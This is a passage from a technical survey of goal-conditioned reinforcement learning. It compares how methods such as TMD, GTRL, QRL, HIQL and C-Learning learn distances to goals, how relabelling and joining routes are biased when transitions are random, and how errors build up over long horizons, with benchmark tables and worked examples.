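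Myers and colleagues prove that repeating these corrections leads to the optimal successor distance from any starting policy that covers all states and actions. The process starts from the recorded distances, which are never shorter than the optimal ones, and the proof shows that it can settle only at the optimal distance. The coverage assumption fails if the dataset contains no example of choosing "go" in D, and it fails for any finite dataset with continuous actions.

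The theorem describes exact corrections, while the practical method adds penalties to the contrastive loss for violating the two conditions. In theory, the weight of the contrastive loss should shrink towards zero during training so that the recorded behaviour matters less over time. Myers and colleagues instead keep the weights constant, with 0.01 or 0.1 for the two conditions, so the learned distance is a compromise between recorded and optimal behaviour. They choose the weight according to how much randomness and stitching they expect in the task.

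Saturation is also a problem for the one-step consistency penalty, because a squared error in e^(−d) would barely distinguish between distant goals. TMD instead minimizes the average of e^(d−d′) − d, where d′ is the distance implied by the next state, including the step itself. This average is smallest when e^(−d) equals the average of e^(−d′), as the condition requires, but the corrections stay noticeable at long distances. In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to random places, using a squared error lowered the success rate from 29 to 16 percent.

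### What the added conditions achieved

Myers and colleagues tested TMD on 16 datasets from *OGBench*, and it had the highest success rate on ten. The table shows some of the success rates, in percent. The last column is for a temporal-difference method that uses an expectile loss to learn values of states without considering actions. "Short" and "long" refer to the recorded trips.

| Task | TMD | CMD | Contrastive | QRL | Expectile |
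|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium humanoid maze, short | 69 | 65 | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| Large humanoid maze, short | 23 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Giant humanoid maze, short | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Large four-legged maze, long | 82 | 84 | 83 | 75 | 16 |
| Large four-legged maze, short | 37 | 29 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| Four-legged maze with teleporters, exploratory data | 50 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 32 |
| Point maze with teleporters, short | 29 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 44 |
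| Robot arm with several objects, noisy data | 20 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 26 |

In the large maze with the four-legged robot, the quasimetric network and the two extra conditions made almost no difference when the recorded trips were long. With short trips, the success rate of contrastive learning dropped from 83 to 11 percent, and that of TMD from 82 to 37. In the medium humanoid maze, CMD came close to TMD, so most of the gain over contrastive learning may come from the quasimetric network alone. The two extra conditions seem to matter more with teleporters and poor data.

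To find out which parts of TMD were necessary, Myers and colleagues removed them one at a time in the point maze with teleporters. Success fell from 29 percent to 10 percent without the contrastive loss, to 13 percent without action invariance, and to 19 percent without one-step consistency. TMD needs all three in this task, but the expectile method did better, at 44 percent, as did an agent that only imitated the recorded trips, at 32 percent.

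### Replacing single steps with recorded stretches

TMD succeeded only 6 percent of the time in the giant humanoid maze. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) raised this to 26.5 percent. Its method drops the contrastive loss and extends the consistency condition to multiple steps. If the agent took action a in state s and was in state w after k steps, the method moves e^(−d((s,a),g)) towards γ^k × e^(−d(w,g)). It also uses a gentler action-invariance penalty whose weight doesn't need tuning.

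The agent's success depended heavily on the length of the stretches. With single steps only, it never reached its goal, and with stretches of exactly 50 steps it succeeded 1.7 percent of the time. A mixture of single steps and longer stretches of random length worked best. Zheng and colleagues think the long stretches carry information quickly from distant goals, while the single steps keep neighbouring distances consistent.

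This method has a weaker guarantee because a recorded stretch includes the agent's detours and delays, so the method no longer aims for the optimal distance in every case. Zheng and colleagues prove only that, in a finite, tabular setting with full coverage, the new policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data.

They also tried the method on a real robot arm. The recordings showed single actions, such as putting one object on a plate, but the test tasks required up to four in a row. Two especially hard tasks were moving four objects one after another and opening a drawer before putting a toy mushroom inside. Of the four methods they tested, only this one and one other ever completed either task.

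## When arrival is a matter of chance

A recorded step proves that the step is possible and, in the ring with working doors, that the agent can repeat it at will. QRL, Transitive RL and DCRL rely on this repeatability when they build long distances from recorded steps. When transitions are random, the agent chooses its action but can't choose the state that follows. The distance then depends on how one counts failed attempts, which some common ways of preparing data leave out.

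### One gamble, several distances

In the teleporter example from Chowdhury and colleagues, the agent is equally likely to land on platform X or platform Y. The trip takes 2 steps in total if it lands on X and 11 if it lands on Y, which is at the far end of a corridor. In a second version, Y is a dead end, and an agent that lands there never reaches the goal. The table compares both versions with an ordinary route that always takes 100 steps. The discounted distance is the base-γ logarithm of the arrival value.

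| Distance to the goal | Teleporter, corridor at Y | Teleporter, dead end at Y | Certain route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiest trip | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Average over trips that arrive | 6.5 | 2 | 100 |
| Average over all trips | 6.5 | infinite | 100 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 6.4 | 71 | 100 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 6.5 | 695 | 100 |

If the agent always arrives, the discounted distance lies between the length of the shortest trip and the average trip length. Raising γ moves it away from the shortest and towards the average. Akella derives the upper bound, the average, from Jensen's inequality and shows that the discounted distance equals it when every trip takes the same time.

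The dead end makes the choice of γ much more important. If an action reaches the goal in n steps with probability p and otherwise never reaches it, its arrival value is pγⁿ and its discounted distance is n + log p / log γ. The second term is the number of steps that the risk of failure adds to the distance. With γ = 0.99, a 1 percent chance of failure adds one step, a 50 percent chance adds 69 and a 99 percent chance adds 458. With γ = 0.999, each of these numbers is about ten times as large.

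An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore prefers the dead-end teleporter, with an arrival value of 0.490, to the certain route, with 0.366. With γ = 0.999 it prefers the certain route, by 0.905 to 0.499. The preference changes at a γ of about 0.993. Researchers often choose γ to make learning work over a certain range of distances, but it also determines how long a detour the agent will take to avoid a risk.

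Taken literally, minimizing the expected number of steps to the goal and maximizing the chance of reaching it never favor opposite choices, although Akella describes a conflict between them. If two routes always reach the goal, they differ only in their expected number of steps. If only one can fail, its expected number of steps is infinite, so the other route is better by both measures. If both can fail, both expected numbers of steps are infinite, and only the chance of reaching the goal separates them.

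The conflict arises because most real strategies can fail, which makes their full averages infinite and therefore useless for comparing them. Researchers often leave out the failures to make the average finite. The dead-end teleporter then averages 2 steps and ranks far ahead of a route that never fails.

Maximising the plain chance of arrival ignores trip length, so a million-step trip that always succeeds ranks above a two-step trip that fails once in a thousand attempts. Akella's method instead maximises a discounted chance of arrival, which ranks policies by their arrival values if the agent stays at the goal.

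### Averages that leave out the failures

In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict how many steps separate two states from the same episode. This is ordinary regression without bootstrapping, and it worked with camera images. In eight hours, a real robot hand learned to turn a valve 180 degrees with ten human judgments about which outcome looked best.

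But an episode contributes to the distance between two states only if the agent visited both. With the dead-end teleporter, every such episode went through X, so the learned distance is 2. Hartikainen and colleagues themselves warn about this with an example in which a risky path reaches the goal in two steps with probability p and otherwise ends in a trap, while a safe path always takes three steps. The distance along the risky path is 2 whatever p is, so an agent that minimises this distance always takes the risky path. Limited episode length adds a smaller bias in the same direction, because it also excludes trips that would have arrived after the episode ended.

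Hartikainen and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent minimise the sum of its distances to the goal over all steps. An agent in a trap keeps adding to that sum, so a risky action becomes less attractive. This depends on the network assigning the trap a large distance, although no recorded trip leads from the trap to the goal. The simulated experiments used deterministic environments, so they don't show how well the remedy handles chance. Even in those environments, minimising the sum worked better than minimising the distance directly, for reasons the researchers say they don't fully understand.

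Akella calculates how bad the mistake can be. One action reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a trap, while another always reaches the goal in two steps. Averaging over only the successful trips favours the first action, because it takes one step instead of two. But with a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first action has a value of −90.1 and the second −1.99. As γ approaches 1, the loss from choosing the first action grows without limit.

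Averaging the number of steps between recorded pairs can even penalise an agent for staying at its goal. Suppose one action has a 0.01 probability of putting the agent at the goal after one step, and the agent is never there afterwards. Another action always puts the agent there after one step, and it stays. The second action has a higher average because its pairs include later steps, when the agent is still at the goal, while the first action's successes are all one step long. The first action therefore seems to reach the goal faster, although it succeeds a hundredth as often.

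In Akella's experiments with simulated robot arms, regression on step counts learned only the easiest of three tasks, which was moving the gripper to a point. A classifier that predicted the number of steps failed at all three. The environments were deterministic, and the randomness came from the agent's choice of actions.

### How relabelling hides bad luck

Hindsight relabelling has a similar bias, because it picks goals from among the states the agent went on to reach. Blier and Ollivier prove that this does no harm in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable from every state. They then construct an environment where it does harm, in which an extra action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. After that action, relabelling can pick only the state where the agent froze, so the action seems to succeed every time. They prove that relabelling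 overestimates the action's value for every goal, and their agent learned to always choose it.

Relabelling can give the wrong distance from the teleporter even when the agent always reaches the goal. Suppose that each episode ends at the goal, and that the substitute goal is a random later state from the same episode. From the teleporter, there are two later states if the agent lands on X and eleven if it lands on Y, so relabelling picks the true goal half the time after X but only one time in eleven after Y. As a result, the agent landed on X in 11 out of 13 examples with this goal. Averaging their arrival values with γ = 0.99 gives a distance of 3.3 steps instead of 6.4. In the dead-end case, the agent landed on X in all of them, and the distance is 2 steps instead of 71.

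In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) compare the result to a habit of running red lights. In their small grid, a robot could choose between a short path past a hazard that stopped it 75 percent of the time and a longer path without risk. A robot trained with relabelling took the short path and succeeded less often than one trained by ordinary Q-learning.

Schramm and colleagues weight each example by comparing how likely the action was to lead to the goal before its outcome was known with how likely the goal was once the outcome had occurred. Lucky outcomes therefore count for less. They argue that an earlier correction failed because it relied on the assumption that the relabelled goal carries no information about the next state, even though the goal is taken from the states that followed.

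Weights alone cannot make up for missing examples, and with the dead-end teleporter, no relabelled example for the true goal shows platform Y. USHER therefore also draws some goals at random. If half the examples for this goal come from random draws and half from relabelling, Y appears in a quarter of them, and a weight of 2 for Y and 2/3 for X restores the even odds.

In their experiments, Schramm and colleagues drew only 1 percent of the substitute goals at random when training the values, which allows weights as high as 100. A few examples with such large weights make learning erratic, so they kept the weights between a lower and an upper limit. Performance was best with limits of about 0.77 and 1.3. In most environments, the resulting bias became negligible only when the upper limit was above 2, so the best limits made learning steadier but left some bias.

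Blier and Ollivier also avoid the bias, by treating each state the agent visits as its own goal when calculating the reward and drawing the goals for all other updates independently of the trajectory. Their estimates are unbiased even in random environments, but have higher variance than estimates from relabelling.

### Joining lucky steps

Relabelling distorts how often each outcome appears in the data. Methods that join routes can go wrong even when the data contain every outcome in the right proportion. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this for the rule behind Transitive RL.

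In their proof, an arrow runs from one state to another whenever some action might lead there in one step. Let L be the smallest number of arrows on any route from s to g. The joining rule starts by giving each arrow the value γ, as if the agent could always follow it. It then repeatedly updates the value from s to g to the largest product of the value from s to some state w and the value from w to g. Each round doubles the route length that the values cover, so after n rounds the value is γ^L for every pair at most 2ⁿ arrows apart. The value never rises above γ^L, because joining a route from s to w with one from w to g gives a route from s to g, which must have at least L arrows.

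A real trip also follows arrows, so it takes at least L steps and is worth at most γ^L. The joined value is therefore never below the optimal value. The two are equal only if some policy is certain to arrive in exactly L steps, as in a deterministic environment. Otherwise the joined value is the value of the luckiest possible trip. For the teleporter with γ = 0.99, the joined value is 0.980, while the optimal value is 0.938 with the corridor and 0.490 with the dead end. More data cannot close the gap, because another lucky jump adds no new arrow.

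The result applies to values stored in a table and an exact maximum over all possible stops. Transitive RL considers only stops on the same recorded trajectory, and it favors larger values without taking the maximum. In the corridor example, its value can fall between those of the lucky and unlucky trips. In the dead-end example, every recorded trip that reaches the goal goes through X, so restricting the stops doesn't help and the value is again 0.980.

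Jeon and Lee acknowledge that DCRL has the same limitation, and explain that the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. This explanation doesn't quite fit the teleporter, where the mistake is to treat X as a stop that the agent can choose. If the policy depends only on the current state and the goal, the time needed to reach X is independent of the time needed to get from X to the goal, so multiplying the two averages is correct for trips through X.

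QRL produces the same error because it limits the learned distance across each recorded step to 1. The jump from the teleporter to X and the step from X to the goal were both recorded, so by the triangle inequality the distance from the teleporter to the goal can be at most 2. Training pushes the distance up to this cap, which is still well below the true average of 6.5 steps. Wang and colleagues derived the method for deterministic environments, where this error cannot occur.

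Temporal-difference learning can also treat a lucky outcome as if the agent had chosen it. *OGBench*'s expectile method learns state values without considering actions, so it cannot separate the effects of good actions from those of luck. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that the method has this optimistic bias but works well in practice. If the method weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates and learns arrival values with γ = 0.99, it puts the teleporter 2.9 steps from the goal with the corridor and 12.5 with the dead end. The original form of the method avoids the bias by first learning a value for each action, averaged over the next states, and only then favouring the better actions.

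### Averaging before joining

Chowdhury and colleagues' method, Grounded Transitive RL (GTRL), corrects the joining rule with ordinary one-step updates, which move the value of an action towards γ times the value at the next recorded state and action. For the teleporter, half of these targets come from X and half from Y, so their average is correct. GTRL also keeps the joining rule, because one-step updates carry information slowly over long distances.

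GTRL draws half of its training goals from later in the same trajectory and half from the whole dataset. Drawing from the whole dataset lets a trip that ended in the dead end serve as an example of failing to reach the goal. It also gives GTRL a one-step target for pairs such as A and D in the earlier dataset of two trips, which Transitive RL never trains on even when chance plays no part.

GTRL fits the plain average of the targets when the goal comes from elsewhere in the dataset. If the goal lies ahead on the same trajectory, GTRL instead takes the larger of the one-step target and the joined value, and favours high targets as strongly as Transitive RL does.

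GTRL also corrects the bias of relabelling. It weights each example by the value of the action divided by γ times the value at the next state. Both values come from the critic, so GTRL needs no additional network. Goals from the same trajectory are drawn at geometrically distributed delays, as in contrastive learning. If the agent stays at its goal, X appears in 52.3 percent of the examples relabelled this way for the corridor teleporter. Weights of 0.957 for X and 1.047 for Y make the odds even again. Errors in the critic's values carry over to the weights.

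In an idealised table, GTRL's values are guaranteed only to end up between the behaviour value and the value of the luckiest trip. The optimal value lies in the same range, but the theorem doesn't establish how close GTRL comes to it. For the dead-end teleporter, the range runs from the correct value, 0.490, to 0.980. GTRL can still overestimate values somewhat because it takes the larger of two targets.

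### Results on nineteen tasks

Chowdhury and colleagues tested GTRL on three groups of *OGBench* tasks. Four tasks are mazes with teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one of those exits is a dead end. Five tasks have only short recorded trips, and the agent may have to combine up to eight of them. The other ten are standard deterministic maze and robot-arm tasks. The table shows average success rates in percent. "Expectile, states" is the optimistic method described above, and "expectile, actions" is its original form.

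| Method | Teleporters | Short trips | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTRL | 42.2 | 35.2 | 72.7 |
| Transitive RL | 32.5 | 9.8 | 55.2 |
| Expectile, states | 38.0 | 12.8 | 38.0 |
| Expectile, actions | 26.2 | 21.3 | 53.5 |
| Contrastive | 21.5 | 16.4 | 38.2 |
| QRL | 14.2 | 24.8 | 12.2 |
| Imitation | 28.2 | 13.8 | 7.2 |

GTRL had the highest average in every group, though not the highest score on every task. Contrastive learning was one point ahead in a teleporter maze for a four-legged robot. In a large maze for a moving point, where the recorded trips were short, QRL reached 84 percent and no other method exceeded 34 percent.

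GTRL's advantage over Transitive RL was smallest in the teleporter mazes, at 9.7 points, compared with 17.5 on the standard tasks and 25.4 on those with short trips. Most of GTRL's gain therefore has little to do with randomness in the environment. Experiments that removed one part of the method at a time support this. Removing goals from the whole dataset lowered success by up to 60.6 points on deterministic tasks and up to 20.1 on random ones. Removing the correction for relabelling made little difference on deterministic tasks, where the correct weight is always 1, but lowered success on random ones.

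Plain averaging for goals drawn from elsewhere in the dataset also improved success. When Chowdhury and colleagues favoured high targets for those goals too, success fell by about 9 points on two stochastic tasks and by 40.2 and 25.3 points in two deterministic mazes, so this optimism is harmful even when the environment has no randomness.

An unbiased value also doesn't guarantee a successful agent. In the teleporter mazes, the optimistic expectile method beat its less biased original form by almost 12 points. Plain imitation, which learns no values, beat both QRL and contrastive learning. QRL had the lowest average there, which fits the luckiest-trip argument, but it also did badly on standard tasks, where that argument doesn't apply.

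Success rates also depend on how the agent gets its policy from the critic. GTRL trains a second network to choose actions that the critic values highly while staying close to the recorded actions. Chowdhury and colleagues tuned the weight on staying close for each task, from 0.03 to 10, with 0.1 and 10 for the two point mazes with teleporters. They also tuned the discount factor and the weight on short distances, but left the other methods at their existing settings. Part of GTRL's lead may come from this tuning, and success rates do not measure whether GTRL's learned values match the true arrival values.

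The comparison doesn't include Temporal Metric Distillation, whose one-step consistency condition also averages over possible next states. Myers and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it is the first method that uses quasimetric distances to learn optimal policies from fixed data even when transitions are random.

### Learning when the agent will arrive

Another approach is to keep the possible arrival times separate and combine them later. Hejna, Gao and Sadigh (2023), in *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data*, train a classifier to predict the whole distribution of step counts between two states in the data. They then calculate a soft minimum,

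d(s,g) = −α log E[e^(−k/α)],

where k is the number of steps and E denotes the average over the predicted distribution. A small α gives nearly the shortest recorded trip, and a larger one gives more weight to the rest. With α = −1/log γ, the formula is the same as for the discounted distance. The difference is that k covers only recorded trips that arrived, so the dead-end teleporter is still two steps from the goal.

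Hejna and colleagues assume a deterministic environment. If recorded trips between two states differ in length there, the agents must have acted differently, so a new agent can copy the shortest trip. With random transitions, the shortest trip may have been short only by luck. Their method, which uses no bootstrapping, did better than imitation on 23 of 27 datasets.

Akella's method, Distributional NCE, accounts for attempts that fail to reach the goal. It extends the contrastive critic with a separate yes-or-no output for each number of steps t, which estimates whether the agent is at the goal after exactly t steps. A classifier over step counts in effect assumes that the agent arrives, because its probabilities must add up to 1. Separate outputs can all be close to 0 if the agent will probably fail, and several can be close to 1 if it arrives and stays. In the experiments, the critic had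 21 outputs, the last of which covered all longer times.

To choose actions, the method converts each answer into a probability relative to how common the goal is, and adds these up with weights that shrink by a factor of γ per step. The sum is the same quantity that an ordinary contrastive critic learns, so the method doesn't change the agent's objective. It still improved success over the best earlier method, by 24 percent when a robot arm pushed an object and by 20 percent when one moved an object between two bins. Dividing the probabilities by their total gives a distribution of step counts, whose average again leaves out failures.

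In a simulated driving task, an agent that aimed for a high chance of arrival was slower and less reliable than one rewarded for progress towards the goal. The first agent, which used Distributional NCE, reached the goal 85 percent of the time and took 37.5 steps on average. The second always arrived and took 20.1 steps, close to the 18.5 of a planner with an exact model of the car's motion. Discounting favours early arrival, but Akella concludes that this incentive was too weak in practice.

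Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, instead give the agent a deadline. They define C(s,a,g,h) as the best possible chance of reaching g within h steps if the agent first takes action a. The value is 1 if the agent is already at the goal and 0 if it is elsewhere with no steps left. Otherwise,

C(s,a,g,h) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × max C(s′,a′,g,h−1).

The sum averages over random outcomes and the maximum selects the best next action a′, so the formula handles chance separately from choice. A later deadline never lowers the best chance of success. As a counterpart of the triangle inequality, the chance of getting from s to g within h₁ + h₂ steps is at least the chance of getting from s to w within h₁ steps times the chance of getting from w to g within h₂ steps.

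With a deadline, the choice between the dead-end teleporter and the certain route depends on how many steps the agent has, not on a discount factor. If it has between 2 and 99 steps, the teleporter gives it a 50 percent chance of reaching the goal in time and the certain route gives it none. With 100 steps or more, the certain route is better. Naderian and colleagues saw the same change in a frozen-lake grid, where the agent slips sideways on one move in five and can fall into holes. The agent took the direct path beside the holes when the deadline was 6 steps and went around them when it was 24.

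This flexibility requires the network to take the deadline as an additional input and learn a chance of success for each one. Naderian and colleagues argue that these chances can be easier to learn than discounted values. If the best action reaches the goal in five steps and another takes seven, the discounted values with γ = 0.99 are 0.951 and 0.932, and a small error can reverse their order. With a deadline of five steps and no randomness, the chances of success are 1 and 0. Their agent parked a simulated car close enough to its goal 86 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Q-learning with relabelling. It turned a pen in a robot hand to the right position 40 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Q-learning with relabelling.

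Someone also has to choose the deadline. Naderian and colleagues suggest setting a threshold, such as 90 percent of the best achievable chance, and using the shortest deadline that meets it. In the choice between the dead-end teleporter and the certain route, a threshold of 90 percent gives a deadline of 100 steps, and one of 40 percent gives a deadline of 2. The threshold therefore determines how much risk to accept, as the discount factor did, but is easier to interpret.

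The best chances of reaching the goal by different deadlines do not together describe the arrival times of any single policy. In this example, the best chance is 50 percent within 2 steps and 100 percent within 100 steps. No single policy achieves both, because an agent that tries the teleporter first may end up in the dead end.

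## Distant goals, missing data and goals that are not single states

Learned distances can mislead an agent even in a deterministic environment. If the goal is d steps away, the first step of a shortest route leaves it d − 1 steps away, so an agent with exact distances can always find an action that brings the goal one step nearer. Learned distances don't guarantee that the agent can identify such an action.

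### False minima

If distance is counted in steps and every learned distance is off by less than half a step, an agent that always moves to the next state with the smallest learned distance still takes a shortest route. Suppose the agent is d steps from the goal. The best next state is d − 1 steps from the goal, so its learned distance is below d − ½. The state the agent picks has a learned distance no larger than that, so its true distance is below d. Since true distances are whole numbers, it is at most d − 1.

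Larger errors can create a false minimum, a state other than the goal that looks closer to the goal than any state the agent can move to from it. Suppose the goal in the ring is D, and the learned distances are 2.4 steps from A and 2.6 from B, instead of 3 and 2. The agent then stays in A forever or, if it cannot wait, may move endlessly between A and the best-looking neighbour. An error of 0.6 steps is 20 percent of a three-step trip but only 0.2 percent of a 300-step trip, so learned distances to faraway goals need far greater relative accuracy. The agent's route depends on how the errors differ between neighbouring states. If every distance were 10 percent too long, their order would be unchanged and the agent would still take the shortest route.

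*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) examines where agents end up in small deterministic grids. A network learned values for every pair of squares from a reward of 1 on arrival, and the agent always moved to the neighbouring square with the highest value. For a given goal, each square therefore has exactly one successor, so every path must end at the goal, on a square where the agent keeps pushing against a wall, or in a loop.

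Dash trained 20 networks by temporal-difference learning on an open 8-by-8 grid, changing only the random seed. Across all starting squares and goals, the networks reached the goal 44 percent of the time on average, with individual networks ranging from 26 to 67 percent. One network reached the goal at (3,4) from every starting square, but when the goal was (4,3), it got stuck in a loop elsewhere from most starting squares. The two goals are mirror images on an open grid, so the average true distance to each is the same.

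Dash sorted all 7,760 combinations of network and goal across five settings by where the paths ended. The settings included a larger grid and one with a narrow passage.

| Where the paths end | Share of cases, % | Average success, % |
|---|---|---|
| At the goal, from at least three quarters of squares | 17 | 94 |
| In one trap, from at least half of squares | 54 | 7 |
| Split among several endings | 25 | 24 |
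| Other mixtures | 4 | 55 |

Success fell as the starting point got farther from the goal, but it still varied widely among goals at similar distances. A better predictor was the share of squares next to the goal from which the agent would step into it. When this share was at most half, success was usually below 25 percent. In the main setting, this rule was right for 92 percent of the goals it applied to, and it covered 93 percent of the goals with success that low. However, the agent can still fail to reach a goal that it would enter from every neighbouring square, because it can get stuck in a trap before it gets close.

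These networks were small and trained for only 500 episodes, so the shares say little about how common traps are after longer training.

### How errors build up

Temporal-difference learning can fit each update closely and still get long distances badly wrong. Suppose a network's output is always 0.01 steps below its target. The estimate for the state next to the goal is then 0.01 steps too low, and each state further back adds another 0.01, so the estimate for a state 3,000 steps away is 30 steps too low. If each update spans 64 steps, only 47 updates separate that state from the goal, and the error is about half a step. Errors of random sign would partly cancel, though less so if the agent bootstraps from the action with the shortest estimated distance.

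*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tests this with a combination lock, a line of states where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 without discounting, so no failure can come from the loss of resolution that discounting causes. The data covered all the states evenly. Networks trained with one-step and 64-step updates matched their targets about equally well, but the values learned from one-step updates were much farther from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the goal. The success rate with one-step updates also dropped sooner as the line grew from 256 to 4,096 states. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

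The lock is also hard because the network has to detect the smallest difference in value between right and wrong actions in the states where its errors are largest. In the first of 4,096 states, the goal is 4,095 steps away, but a wrong action adds only one step.

### Trusting only short distances

Eysenbach and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by using only short learned distances. In their graph of visited states, they kept an edge only if its predicted length was below a cut-off. The agent adds up these edges to find the shortest path, heads for the first waypoint on it, and plans again at the next step. Once the goal is within the cut-off and closer than the next waypoint, the agent heads straight for it.

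In the ring, suppose the network wrongly puts D 1.8 steps from A. A cut-off of 1.5 removes this edge and leaves only the doors, whose lengths add up to the correct three steps. The cut-off does not help if the network puts D only one step from A. Eysenbach and colleagues call such an error a wormhole, because a path that uses it would require the agent to teleport. A shortest-path search tends to pick wormholes because they make paths look shorter. A graph of 1,000 states has almost a million ordered pairs, so if one pair in 100,000 looks falsely close, the graph has about ten wormholes.

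To reduce this risk, they trained several networks on the same data and planned with either the average or the largest of the networks' predictions, which worked about equally well. Using several networks raised success by 10 to 20 percent for goals at least ten steps away.

They tested the method in simulated houses, where the agent saw only camera images. Its success rate stayed around 90 percent for goals up to 20 steps away, while the other methods' success rates dropped quickly. In 22 houses not used for training, they gave the planner 1,000 images collected at random in each house. The agent then reached almost 80 percent of goals ten steps away and 40 percent of goals 20 steps away. Without planning, the same goal-conditioned policy reached fewer than 20 percent of goals ten steps away and almost none 20 steps away.

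Accurate distances seem to have mattered more than the policy that follows the waypoints. An earlier method also searched a graph but learned its distances from random behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues used that method's policy in their own agent, and success did not change. But the earlier method's distances were worse than theirs at predicting which goals the agent could reach.

### One set of values, two policies

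Searching a graph at every step takes a lot of computation. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search with a learned policy that chooses subgoals. The method, Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning, learns a single value function and derives two policies from it. A high-level policy picks a state about k steps ahead as the subgoal, and a low-level policy picks the action that leads towards it. Both policies imitate the recorded data, with more weight on the subgoals or actions that raise the value most.

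It may seem odd that two policies can get more out of the same flawed values than one. Park and colleagues explain it with an agent on a line that can move one unit left or right. The goal is T steps to the right, and the error in each learned distance is random, with a standard deviation of σ times the true distance. A single policy compares the two neighbouring positions and picks the wrong one with probability

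Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose T = 100 and σ = 0.1. The two positions are 99 and 101 steps from the goal, a difference of 2, but the error in that difference has a standard deviation of about 14. The agent goes the wrong way 44 percent of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

If the high-level policy instead compares subgoals 10 steps to either side, their distances differ by 20 steps and the error in that difference is still about 14 steps, so the policy chooses wrongly 8 percent of the time. The low-level policy then has a subgoal only 10 steps away. At that distance the error in the difference is about 1.4 steps, and the low-level policy also chooses wrongly 8 percent of the time. The probability of a wrong move is therefore at most 16 percent.

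This calculation assumes that the errors at neighbouring positions are independent. In a network that changes smoothly, they are probably similar and partly cancel, so a single policy may do better than the formula implies.

In experiments, HIQL nevertheless clearly outperformed a single policy that used the same kind of values. In a large maze for a four-legged robot, HIQL succeeded 88 percent of the time and the single policy 51 percent. In an even larger maze, the rates were 53 and 22 percent. Park and colleagues also compared the agents' actions with the correct ones in mazes that the agents had not seen in training. For goals at least 50 steps away, HIQL chose correctly 60 percent of the time and the single policy 48 percent. Over all goals, the gap was smaller, at 68 to 60 percent.

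### Taking longer steps

HIQL still did badly in the longest *OGBench* mazes. In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested which policy was causing the failures by replacing the high-level policy's subgoals with correct ones, always the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path. Success rose to around 90 percent on eight difficult maze datasets, many of which had given HIQL less than 20 percent. The low-level policy could evidently walk to a nearby subgoal, but the high-level policy was choosing bad ones.

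They traced the bad choices to values in the wrong order. Near the goal, HIQL's values rose steadily along a near-optimal trip, as they should. Farther away, they often rose and fell, so the high-level policy sometimes learned to avoid subgoals that led toward the goal.

Their remedy, option-aware values, treats n recorded steps as one when learning the values for the high-level policy. (An option is a sequence of actions that the agent treats as one.) The penalty and the discount then apply once every n steps, and information from the goal passes through n times fewer updates. The next table compares this with HIQL and with HIQL using a discount factor raised to give distant values the same spread. "Order" is the percentage of comparisons along near-optimal trips in which the later state had the higher value. The two states were 25 steps apart for the four-legged robot and 100 for the humanoid.

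| Maze and data | HIQL: success, order | Higher γ: success, order | Option-aware: success, order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, four-legged, exploratory | 4, 75 | 3, 76 | 75, 97 |
| Giant, four-legged, short trips | 2, 91 | 0, 79 | 37, 94 |
| Large, humanoid, short trips | 12, 76 | 22, 75 | 57, 89 |
| Giant, humanoid, short trips | 28, 71 | 2, 72 | 79, 94 |

Raising the discount factor mostly did not help, so the shorter chain of updates must matter as well as the wider spread of values. The order score is only a rough guide to success. In the giant maze for the four-legged robot, the score rose by three points while success rose from 2 to 37 percent.

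Very large values of n made the order worse again. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* notes that such methods assume near-optimal behaviour within short stretches of the data.

The multistep quasimetric method of Zheng and colleagues also learns from stretches of recorded trajectories, but it has a single policy and no subgoals. Its quasimetric network is meant to join the stretches into longer routes. In the giant humanoid maze, the method had a success rate of 26.5 percent with its usual mixture of single steps and longer stretches, and 17.8 percent when stretch lengths were drawn uniformly from 1 to 50 steps.

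Zheng and colleagues also built a larger maze for the four-legged robot. It was 50 percent larger than any in *OGBench* and took up to 4,000 steps to cross, but the recorded trips were only four metres long. Of the four methods they compared in this maze, including HIQL, only theirs ever reached the goal. HIQL did better than their method at moving objects with a robot arm using camera images.

These methods are hard to rank across papers because differences in settings can evidently outweigh differences in design. Zheng and colleagues describe their result in the giant humanoid maze as a tenfold improvement on the best earlier methods, including HIQL. But Ahn and colleagues report 28 percent for HIQL on a dataset of the same name, slightly more than Zheng and colleagues' method achieved.

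### Far, unreachable or unknown

Better updates cannot supply routes that are missing from the data. Suppose the only recording from the ring is a trip from A through B and C to D, where the agent then waits. Nobody has tried the door from D to A. The number that an agent learns for the distance from D to A depends on its method:

| Method | Learned distance from D to A |
|---|---|
| Step counts from 0, all actions considered | 0, the starting value of the untried door |
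| Step counts, only recorded actions considered | one step more after every update |
| Discounted penalty with γ = 0.9, recorded actions only | the value approaches −10, so the distance grows without limit |
| Row of bins | "this many steps or more" |
| QRL | grows until training stops or the push apart fades |
| Contrastive learning | grows as long as training uses A as a negative example for D |
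| Regression on recorded pairs | no target, so it depends on what the network learned about similar pairs |

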